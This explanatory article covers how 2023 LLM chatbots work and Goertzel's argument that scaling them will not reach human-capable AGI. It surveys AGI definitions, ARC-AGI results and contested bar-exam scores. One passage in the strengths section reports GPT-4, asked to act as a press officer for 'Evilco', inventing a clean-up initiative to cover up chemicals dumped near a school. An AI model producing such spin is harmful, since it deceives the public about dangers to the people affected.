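# Generative AI versus AGI: what the large language models of 2023 could do, why they failed, and whether scaling them leads to general intelligence

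## How the chatbots of 2023 worked and what was claimed about them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use such a model through a chat window. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023, and by that summer Google and Meta had released rivals, Bard and Llama 2. All of these are interactive LLMs, chat systems in which an LLM does most of the processing, including calling any outside tools. Because a single system could write an essay, debug a program and answer exam questions, people asked whether developing the method further would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and act well across very different tasks and situations, including ones its builders did not prepare it for.

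In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, the researcher who popularised the term AGI, traced the chatbots' failures to their design. He concluded that step-by-step improvement would not give them the full range of human abilities.

### From a question to an answer

When a user in 2023 typed "Which river flows through Vienna?", the chat program first split the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each and rare words several, so this question has about six: *Which*, *river*, *flows*, *through*, *Vienna* and the question mark. The program also added markers for the start and end of the user's turn, and often some standing instructions from the company. The network has a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector is a long list of numbers fixed during training, and the network computes with these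 vectors.

The computation follows a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The paper's model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and used vectors of 512 numbers. Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence one position at a time. During training, the transformer processes all positions at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The larger version of the model took three and a half days to train on eight such chips.

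Its central operation is attention, which mixes information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

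Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. In an invented example that ignores the other tokens, the query at the question mark gives products of 24 with the key for *Vienna*, 16 with *river* and 8 with *Which*. With keys of length 64, as in the 2017 model, the formula divides each product by 8, giving 3, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result at the question mark is mostly the value from *Vienna*, with a substantial share from *river*.

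The 2017 model ran eight such operations side by side in each layer, each with its own learned tables. A small ordinary network then processed each position separately. Every step added its result to what was already there, and the whole block repeated six times. Since attention ignores word order, the designers added a signal for position to each vector at the start. The half of the network that generates text also has a mask, which sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity. Their weight is then zero, so each prediction depends only on what came before. The GPT models keep this half. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how large GPT-4 is, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls it a "Transformer-style model" and does not give its size, hardware or training computation.

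After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the Vienna question, these might be 0.7 for *The*, 0.2 for *Vienna* and small fractions for thousands of other tokens. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. A low temperature makes the most likely token almost certain to be drawn, while a higher one gives less likely tokens a better chance. This random draw is the main reason the same question could get different answers.

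If the draw gives *The*, the program appends it to the text and runs the network again, now with *Danube* as the likely next token, then again for *flows*, until the network produces a marker that ends the answer. Every token takes one pass through the same number of layers, whether the question is about Vienna or a hard theorem. The system can use more computation on a problem only by writing more text, which becomes input to later passes. No step in this loop checks the sentence against a source such as a map of Austria, though some systems of 2023 could call outside software. In those systems, the LLM wrote a request, and the surrounding program passed it to a tool such as the calculating engine Wolfram Alpha and added the reply to the text as further input.

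### Training, and what stopped when it ended

The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the same computation on existing text and compare each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes bring large penalties. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each of the network's weights, the numbers it uses in its computation, contributed to the penalty, and the training program adjusts them all slightly to lower it. This process, repeated over an enormous amount of text, is called next-token prediction. OpenAI trained its models on material from the internet and data it had licensed.

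After this stage, a model only continues text, so it might follow the question about Vienna with one about Budapest, as a quiz would, instead of answering it. Companies therefore trained the model further on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper on an earlier model, describes the method. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (adjustment by reward) then changes the LLM's weights towards answers that score well. The finished chatbot still produced one token at a time, but its probabilities were no longer simply estimates of what a web page would contain. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after this extra training, and concluded that the exam results came mainly from the first stage.

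The weights were fixed once training ended, so nothing a user typed changed them. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from its experience" and generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. Beyond its training, a chatbot could use only what fit into the context window, the stretch of text that the network could process at one time. If the user went on to ask "And through Budapest?", the program fed in the whole conversation again, and the follow-up made sense only because the first question was still in the input. A new conversation started without that earlier text. The window was limited partly because long texts take a lot of computation. Attention compares every position with every other, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

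Although a model's weights were frozen, it could often continue a pattern from three or four worked examples in the prompt, an effect known as in-context learning. Goertzel counts this among the real strengths of these systems. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the context window.

### "Sparks" and "off-ramp"

Researchers disagreed about how far LLMs had come, and the dispute began before GPT-4 was public. On February 4, 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wrote on Twitter that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

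The following month OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of human candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to the model because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, described their experiments in a long paper titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel took the paper as the leading example of the view that LLMs were a dramatic milestone on the way to human-level AGI. He also noted that finding sparks of AGI in a system is a weaker claim than calling the system an AGI, though still a stronger claim than research papers usually make.

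GPT-4 did not change LeCun's mind about LLMs. In an interview later that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that researchers, himself included, had not expected LLMs to work so well, but he held that larger models and more data would still not reach human intelligence. He said he disagreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, because Hinton considered LLMs more intelligent and was more hopeful about where they led. According to Northeastern University's *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, LeCun told students that the leading models were far from reasoning and planning as humans and other animals do. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* lists their limitations more fully: little grasp of logic, no understanding of the physical world, no persistent memory, and no hierarchical planning.

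LeCun has not changed his view since. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants systems that learn from video, audio and scientific data to predict the results of an action and use the prediction to plan. By then he had a company, AMI Labs, which had raised over a billion dollars. His view in 2023 was harder to attribute to self-interest, because it went against a product his employer was building.

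Goertzel's position is between the two camps, and he disagrees with both. He grants that GPT-4 and similar models exceeded what almost all experts expected, but he calls them "closed-scope", meaning that their competence covers a fixed though enormous range of tasks exemplified on the internet. He disagrees that LLMs are an off-ramp from the path to AGI and thinks it plausible that they will become significant components of one.

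Goertzel used "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a book he co-edited in 2005 and of a conference series that started the following year, though he acknowledges that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. He signed the 2023 paper with three affiliations, SingularityNET, TrueAGI and OpenCog, and he co-designed the OpenCog framework. Its newer version, Hyperon, stores knowledge in a large network of typed nodes and links, on which logical reasoning, evolutionary program learning and other methods work together. An LLM can be attached to it as one module among several. Goertzel's conclusion about LLMs therefore also promotes the kind of system he builds, which is a reason to check his argument but not to assume it is wrong. The paper arose from conversations with Gary Marcus, another critic of LLMs.

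### Goertzel's argument in four premises

Goertzel does not number his steps. Collected from the abstract, the sections on terminology and the closing pages, they come to this:

1. A human-capable AGI must generalise in an open-ended way, to situations quite unlike those it has met, and must be at least as capable as people in every major aspect of human intelligence.
2. Interactive LLMs have systematic deficits. They produce false statements as fluently as true ones, represent the real world in fragments, falter when reasoning takes many steps, do poorly on questions about other minds, write banal prose, and have no lasting memory or goals of their own.
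3. These deficits come from how the systems are built.
4. Neither modest changes nor more scale will remove the deficits with any amount of computing power that people can realistically obtain.

He concludes that incremental improvement of LLMs is not a viable route to human-capable AGI, although LLMs may be parts of one.

The first premise gives him an advantage because it requires the machine to match people in every major respect. He needs to show only one persistent deficit, while a defender of LLMs has to show that every deficit can be overcome. Someone who requires less of an AGI, such as the ability to do most paid work, could accept the other three premises and still expect LLMs to become AGI.

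The second premise describes the state of things in mid-2023, and Goertzel knew that it would date. He expected particular failures to disappear, sometimes quickly, and said he was interested in the "pattern of achievements vs. confusions" across the whole category of systems. This is a fair answer to anyone who tries one of his test questions on a newer model and finds that it answers correctly. But if whole kinds of failure become rare in later LLMs, the pattern has changed, and the premise has to change too.

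The conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth premises alone. The third makes the fourth believable, because if the failures come from the design, more of the same design should not fix them. Goertzel argues that LLMs represent knowledge as "a huge repository of special cases", with weights that select the cases relevant to the situation, so their output always recycles what was in the training data. But he also allows that transformers sometimes learn more abstract representations when given a lot of repetitive data. The difference between an LLM and a mind that abstracts is then partly one of degree, and the question becomes how much data and computation the abstraction would require. Goertzel gives his judgement on this but does not calculate the amount.

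Goertzel also states the fourth premise in a weaker and a stronger form. In the abstract he limits it to practical terms and realisable computing power, but in the closing pages he writes of LLMs that "no amount of pasting other stuff on top of them" will change what they do. Yet he expects companies to make additions such as weights that update during use, external long-term memory and better planning with tools, and he thinks these could improve LLMs quite significantly. How many such additions a system can include and still count as an improved LLM depends on how he defines an LLM.

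Such forecasts have a poor record, as Goertzel acknowledges. He says that no principled argument had ever shown that LLMs could not do what they were doing by 2023, and that most researchers had relied on intuition, which proved too pessimistic. He quotes his own 2015 remark that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing out of a purely "emergentist" system (one in which such abilities arise from simpler processes), and concedes that the part about language no longer holds. The fourth premise may be better founded than that remark was, but it is still a forecast of the same kind.

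### What "architecture" can mean

Much depends on the third premise. The cause given in it is usually called "architecture", a word that covers at least four different things. Goertzel does not separate them, so the classification that follows is this reference's own.

The fault may lie in what training rewards. Goertzel says these systems invent facts because a system trained to output the most likely continuation will output a likely falsehood when no well-attested truth is available. If he is right, the remedy is to reward something else, and developers could keep the transformer.

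A second possibility is the network itself, which has a fixed number of layers for each token and a particular way of combining information across positions. Goertzel cites Michael Hahn's 2020 work on formal languages, according to which attention cannot handle certain nested structures unless the number of layers or attention operations grows with the input. Such a limit would require a different network or a workaround. Networks have changed since 2023. In Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, only a quarter of the layers use ordinary attention over the whole text, and the rest carry information forward from position to position.

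Some failures may come from what the model was trained on, in which media, for how long and in what stages. When Goertzel tried using LLMs for music search and asked for instrumental pop with no vocals, they listed songs with very prominent singing. As he points out, GPT-4 had never processed any music, only words about it. A model of the same design trained on recordings might do better, though Goertzel doesn't expect a revolution from that, based on his trials with music-generating models.

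Finally, a system may lack parts around the network. A chatbot that starts every conversation from nothing has no store of past conversations and no process for updating its weights. This limitation comes from what its makers built around the transformer, and doesn't show what the same transformer could do with such a store attached.

One failure can have several of these causes at once, and observing it is not enough to distinguish them. Changing one factor while holding the others fixed sometimes is. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, such as popular sayings. GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after the first stage of training, but much better after training on human feedback. The network was the same both times, so at least some of the earlier errors were not caused by the network. Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI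 had not checked whether the feedback data contained questions from the test.

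## What counts as general intelligence

Whether a chatbot's failures keep it from being an AGI depends on what an AGI has to do. Researchers have set very different requirements, so the same 2023 chatbot comes fairly close to meeting one definition and falls far short of another.

### Jobs, rewards and learning

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed that AI would reach human level when machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so good writing alone would not be enough. He argued for one general system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each.

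The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) treats Nilsson's standard as more demanding than Goertzel's 2012 proposal, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes and earns a degree. By 2023 Goertzel found Nilsson's standard fairly lenient. He wrote that an LLM with a somewhat better grasp of reality, connected to suitable interfaces and machinery, might come "quite close" to meeting it. His reading considers only whether the machine can do the work. Nilsson also wanted the machine to learn each job from its employer, and by that measure the chatbots of 2023 were further off, because they lost whatever a user taught them once it left the context window.

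Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not refer to people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define it mathematically:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon$ is the score of an agent $\pi$, a rule that picks each action based on everything the agent has observed so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after every action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

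Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters because different weights could change which of two agents scores higher. The score is also difficult to calculate in practice because no program can find the shortest program in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness therefore built a prototype test that estimates the score from a sample of environments.

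It is hard to say how a chatbot would score on this measure. Most environments that a short program can produce look nothing like English text, so the chatbot's knowledge would rarely help, and its score would depend on how well it picked up unfamiliar patterns within the context window. Goertzel thinks it is unclear whether an LLM or one person would score higher. He is sure only that humanity as a whole would score vastly higher than an LLM.

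Legg and Hutter's formula puts no limit on the agent's computing power. Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, includes a limit by defining intelligence as "adaptation to the environment using limited resources". On this view, knowledge stored during training counts toward intelligence only if it helps the system cope when conditions change. Goertzel judges that LLMs can adapt to fairly minor variations on their training data, but that a single human adapts far better.

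François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new task differed from that experience. By this measure, GPT-4's bar exam result would mean little unless we knew how much legal text and how many practice questions its training included.

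Goertzel's standard is the human-capable AGI, which must at least match people in every major respect. He avoids the phrase "human-level" because computers already multiply large numbers far better than anyone, and a machine that at least matched people at everything would be vastly better than them at many things. A machine that falls short of people in any major respect fails his standard, however strong its other abilities. Legg and Hutter instead add up rewards, so success in some environments can make up for failure in others, and Nilsson requires only that a machine be able to do most jobs.

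### A wide but closed scope

Goertzel classes LLMs as narrow AI, the old term for programs such as chess computers, but says people fail to notice this because an LLM's range is broader than any individual mind's. He therefore prefers the term "closed-scope", which describes a system that has a fixed range of tasks, cannot apply what it has learned to very different kinds of contexts, and cannot rethink a task in light of the wider world.

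His evidence is historical. Many of the tasks with examples on the internet are things nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago, and he expects the internet of fifty years from now to contain things we cannot conceive of. But this compares one program with all of humanity over a century, and very few individuals invent a new kind of task. The comparison gives a good reason to doubt that an LLM of 2023 could have replaced human culture, but a much weaker reason to rank it below an ordinary person.

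A new task made from familiar parts is a harder case for the idea. One such task comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. It asks for examples of "equiantonyms", which it defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as *fast* and *slow*. The internet has plenty of lists of opposites and plenty of letter counting, but it probably had no lists of equiantonyms before the essay.

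Whether a chatbot can go beyond its scope depends partly on how that scope is defined. If the scope includes only tasks that literally appear in the training data, a correct answer to a question outside that data disproves the claim that a chatbot cannot go beyond it. If the scope also includes every combination of those tasks, such an answer doesn't disprove the claim, but counterexamples are hard to find, since most of what people do in a day also combines things they already knew. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily support the claim, because the chatbot may have failed due to receiving tokens instead of letters, which is a problem with its input and not its scope.

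Testing the "closed scope" claim requires some measure of how far a task lies from the training data, but Goertzel supplies only the phrase "qualitatively very different". Such a measure could include how many familiar steps the system has to combine and whether the user states the rule, as with equiantonyms, or leaves the system to discover it. The claim is most plausible for tasks that combine many steps and leave the rule unstated.

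### Difference in kind or in degree

The word "closed" reflects a broader conviction, which Goertzel named the core AGI hypothesis in 2014. It holds that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from doing so with narrower ones. Most people in the research community around his AGI conferences have based their work on some version of this hypothesis. Researchers drawn to AGI by the success of neural networks tend to expect that improving those networks step by step will lead to AGI.

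Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defend the gradual view with work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on apparent jumps in ability. A small model fails every problem with five-digit numbers, while a large enough one solves most of them, so the skill seems to appear suddenly. Scoring only whole answers can create this impression. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.5, 33% when $p$ is 0.8 and 77% when $p$ is 0.95. With partial credit for single digits, the same improvement looks gradual.

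This is a good reason to distrust reports of sudden new abilities, but it does not refute the core AGI hypothesis. A method can raise arithmetic scores smoothly and still fail to meet some other requirement of general intelligence, such as learning a job over several months. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between systems that perform a predetermined set of tasks and systems that a user can instruct to do new ones. They agree with Goertzel that there is a boundary, but disagree with him about which side GPT-4 was on.

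### The claim that AGI had arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that the chatbots of 2023 had reached general intelligence. They compare them to ENIAC, built in 1945, which was slow and unreliable but was the first true general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for any calculation. In their view, ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had many flaws but were already general in the topics, tasks, languages and media they could handle. Most importantly, users could instruct them, and in-context learning extended their range from what the training text contained to whatever a user could describe.

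Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. An empirical critic says that a method will not work, which a good test can settle. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also be built a certain way to count as AGI, for example with explicit symbols and rules of logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism because they hold that passing a sufficient test is enough, however the system works inside. Their objection does not defeat Goertzel's argument, since he uses architecture to explain observable failures. But if those failures disappeared, architecture alone would not be enough to support his conclusion.

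Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He described the essay as one of many premature announcements dating back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that computer vision could be solved in a summer. In a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called the claim a "maze of hype and moving goalposts".

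The comparison with ENIAC has a more basic weakness. A computer is general-purpose because it executes any correct program that fits in its memory. A chatbot accepts any instruction but may not carry it out properly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that it performs "competently" at almost any information task that people can do, provided the task can be put and answered in language and has a measurable result. Those conditions exclude physical work and much else. Even for the remaining tasks, "competently" was generous, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that these systems made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They argue convincingly that narrow AI had become the wrong name for GPT-4, but they do not show that it met Nilsson's standard, let alone Goertzel's.

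According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, four of the university's academics have since revived the claim, arguing in a Comment in *Nature* that human-level AGI has already arrived.

### Two ways to keep score

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes-or-no answer, and two groups of researchers have proposed something similar.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, appeared a month after the essay and rates systems separately on performance and generality. An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be general, a system has to reach its level across a wide range of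 non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Under this scheme the chess computer Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso, and ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were emerging AGI. Competent AGI did not yet exist. Both camps of 2023 could find some support in the scheme, since it classes the chatbots as general but puts them at the lowest level. However, the paper does not supply the set of tasks needed to determine when a system has reached a higher level.

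*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It supplies tests for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from decades of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
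|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4's profile fits Goertzel's description of the 2023 models well, since it shows a great deal of knowledge but no points for reasoning on new problems. GPT-5's 7 points for such reasoning are harder to reconcile with the idea that a language model's scope is permanently closed. GPT-5's zero for storing memories supports Goertzel, though that score may reflect what the developers built around the network.

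The total is somewhat suspect because the equal weights are a choice, and nobody has shown that a system with 57 points is 57% of the way to general intelligence. The cap of 10 points per ability is a better feature because it prevents a model that does mathematics far beyond any adult from using that strength to make up for a gap elsewhere. Only a system without gaps can reach 100, so at the top of the scale the scheme comes close to Goertzel's rule that the weakest ability decides the result.

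### Puzzles with unstated rules

In 2019 Chollet released a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns each input grid into its output. In an invented example, every input has a grey line down the middle and some red squares on the left, and the output adds their mirror image on the right. The test input might have blue squares above a horizontal line, which the solver would have to mirror below it. The solver must produce the whole output grid with every cell correct. The puzzles need only simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge from the internet gives little advantage.

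In 2024 GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, solved only about 5% of the puzzles. That December OpenAI presented o3, an early reasoning model, which is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had used many of the public practice puzzles in training, though the test puzzles were different. Because o3 was still an LLM, the low scores of earlier models cannot have marked a limit of LLMs in general. By Chollet's own standard, the 87.5% score was less impressive than it looks, because the last 12 points took so much more computation.

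ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with the same format but puzzles that combine more rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the winning scores in competitions with limited computing power were 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, when 1,455 teams took part. Commercial models without those limits improved faster. By March 2026 The Decoder called both versions effectively saturated, largely because of better software around the models.

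That month ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3, the third version and the first to change the format. It consists of turn-based games. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, presents them as a test of these abilities in unfamiliar surroundings. The games are much closer to the difficult end of Goertzel's claim than equiantonyms are, because nobody tells the system the rules.

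The score compares how many actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI disputed what this score measured and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blamed the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's actions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised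 old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues reported about 99% on those games with a harness that made models write each game's mechanism as a program and test it, though ARC Prize had not verified the result.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, Astra, on non-public games. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. It scored 99.9% on a second harness, which keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from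 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in about two months.

The lower figure is the right one for comparing models. The higher one is at least as relevant to Goertzel's argument, because his category of interactive LLMs includes the software around the network as long as the LLM is the main component. The second harness mostly lets the model keep its own reasoning, and it would be odd to call this outside help. At maximum effort on that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but now says Astra has passed human parity on efficiency.

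ARC Prize regards the result as real progress in generalisation and a step change in what leading models can do. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and these games test a small part of that ability. They have deterministic rules, fixed goals and a definite end. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve them on the standard harness, which Astra was still far from doing.

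Goertzel could fairly add that developers can prepare a model for the type of game, which is public, even when the particular games are secret. But he would be conceding a good deal, because the claim in 2023 was that LLMs could not handle contexts very different from their training data. A model that finds the hidden rules and the goal of an unseen game in fewer moves than most people is handling at least some novelty. Anyone who still argues that LLMs have closed scope now has to say in advance which kinds of novelty such a model could not handle.

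## What the models did well, and how much of it was recall

Goertzel credits the chatbots of 2023 with holding fluent conversations over many turns and drawing on a very large store of facts to solve simple problems. They could also turn a loosely worded request into something formal, such as program code or the settings of a graphics program.

One of Goertzel's prompts shows another strength, in-context learning. He told GPT-4 to act as a press officer who hides the wrongdoing of a company named Evilco, and he included two sample answers. In one, the company has fired employees for being black, and the press officer responds by praising a charity event Evilco once hosted. Goertzel then asked about chemicals Evilco had dumped in a lake behind a school. GPT-4 announced an internal investigation and a "Water Clean-Up and Community Health" initiative, which it had made up. It is unclear how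 much GPT-4 learned from the prompt, because it had almost certainly processed many real corporate statements in training, and the examples may only have selected a style it already had.

### Advice for Michael

Goertzel's main example of a strength is everyday ethics. In a dilemma he found on a website, Michael has two friends, Roger and Daniel. Roger has a new girlfriend, Phyllis, and believes the relationship will last. Michael sees them in a restaurant and realises that Phyllis is Daniel's wife. Then Daniel, who suspects an affair, calls to ask if Michael has heard anything. Michael has to decide whether to tell Roger that Phyllis is married, tell Daniel what he knows, do both, or stay silent. Goertzel added a wise friend, Cara, who has to give yes-or-no answers, because ChatGPT otherwise tended to present every side.

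GPT-4 answered no, yes and no. The advice is consistent (Michael should tell Daniel but not Roger), but the reasons for it are much less so. GPT-4 said that Michael should spare Roger the heartbreak out of loyalty, but tell Daniel so that he could make informed decisions about his marriage. It applied neither reason to the other friend, though Daniel would also be heartbroken and Roger would also need to make an informed decision. GPT-4 also advised against speaking to both because this would expose the affair, which telling Daniel does anyway. It did not give better reasons for treating the two friends differently, such as that Daniel asked and Roger did not.

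Goertzel accepts that not everyone would agree with the answer. He claims only that GPT-4 weighed the ethical aspects in a reasonably nuanced and human-like way. GPT-4 found the right considerations, but its weighing of them is the weakest part of the answer. Still, plenty of people give advice this inconsistent. Goertzel reports that GPT-4 also coped with dilemmas about aliens whose customs differ from ours, and the model is unlikely to have had stored answers to those.

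### Searching for music

When Goertzel and his colleagues asked LLMs to recommend songs directly, some supposedly instrumental tracks had singing. They also asked Llama for modern classical music with unusual time signatures and some dissonance, and it listed five pieces, all by Steve Reich. When they repeated the request with the words "not by the great Steve Reich", two of the five recommendations were still by Reich. GPT-4 behaved similarly.

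They then gave the model a smaller job. The prompt listed the tags that a separate music search engine accepts for mood, movement and voice, followed by four example requests with suitable tags. For example, "Mellow reggae music" was tagged *feelGood* and *relaxed* for mood, *groovy* for movement and *male* for voice. The next request was for virtuosic guitar soloing with a jazzy feel and a heavy metal rhythm section. The model returned *adventurous*, *determined*, *driving* and *instrumental*, which the search engine could use to find recordings.

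This worked better because the LLM only had to match one set of words to another and no longer needed information about how any recording sounded. The answer lost some information, since none of its tags refers to jazz or metal, though Goertzel says that more detailed lists also worked if the prompt had more examples. He calls the trials anecdotal and gives no success rates. He expected this kind of translation to transform professional software, but he credits most of the general intelligence in such a system to the person who worked out which part of the job to give the LLM.

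### The bar exam and contaminated tests

Exams measured the models' abilities more precisely. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the SAT, the GRE and other exams written for people, and GPT-4's most famous result was scoring in the top tenth on the bar exam. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that it scored 297, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

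Nobody has disputed that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but the percentile OpenAI claimed is disputed. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the figure compares GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February. Many had failed the previous July and were trying again, so the group scored well below the usual population. Among first-time takers, Martínez puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Tech Brew (2024) reports his figure for everyone who sat a recent July exam as the 69th. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. By Martínez's figures, GPT-4 performed like an ordinary candidate, with slightly below-average essays. That was still remarkable for a program in 2023, though much less than OpenAI had claimed.

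A percentile also doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. A test is contaminated if the training data contained its questions or close copies of them, because the model may then be repeating a stored answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, note that the problem grows with scale, because larger collections of text are more likely to include the test and larger models can memorise more of it.

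The most direct check for recall is to search the training data for strings of words from the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders cannot do it when a company keeps its data secret. Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. They can also reword a question, or change a detail that changes the answer, and see whether the score falls.

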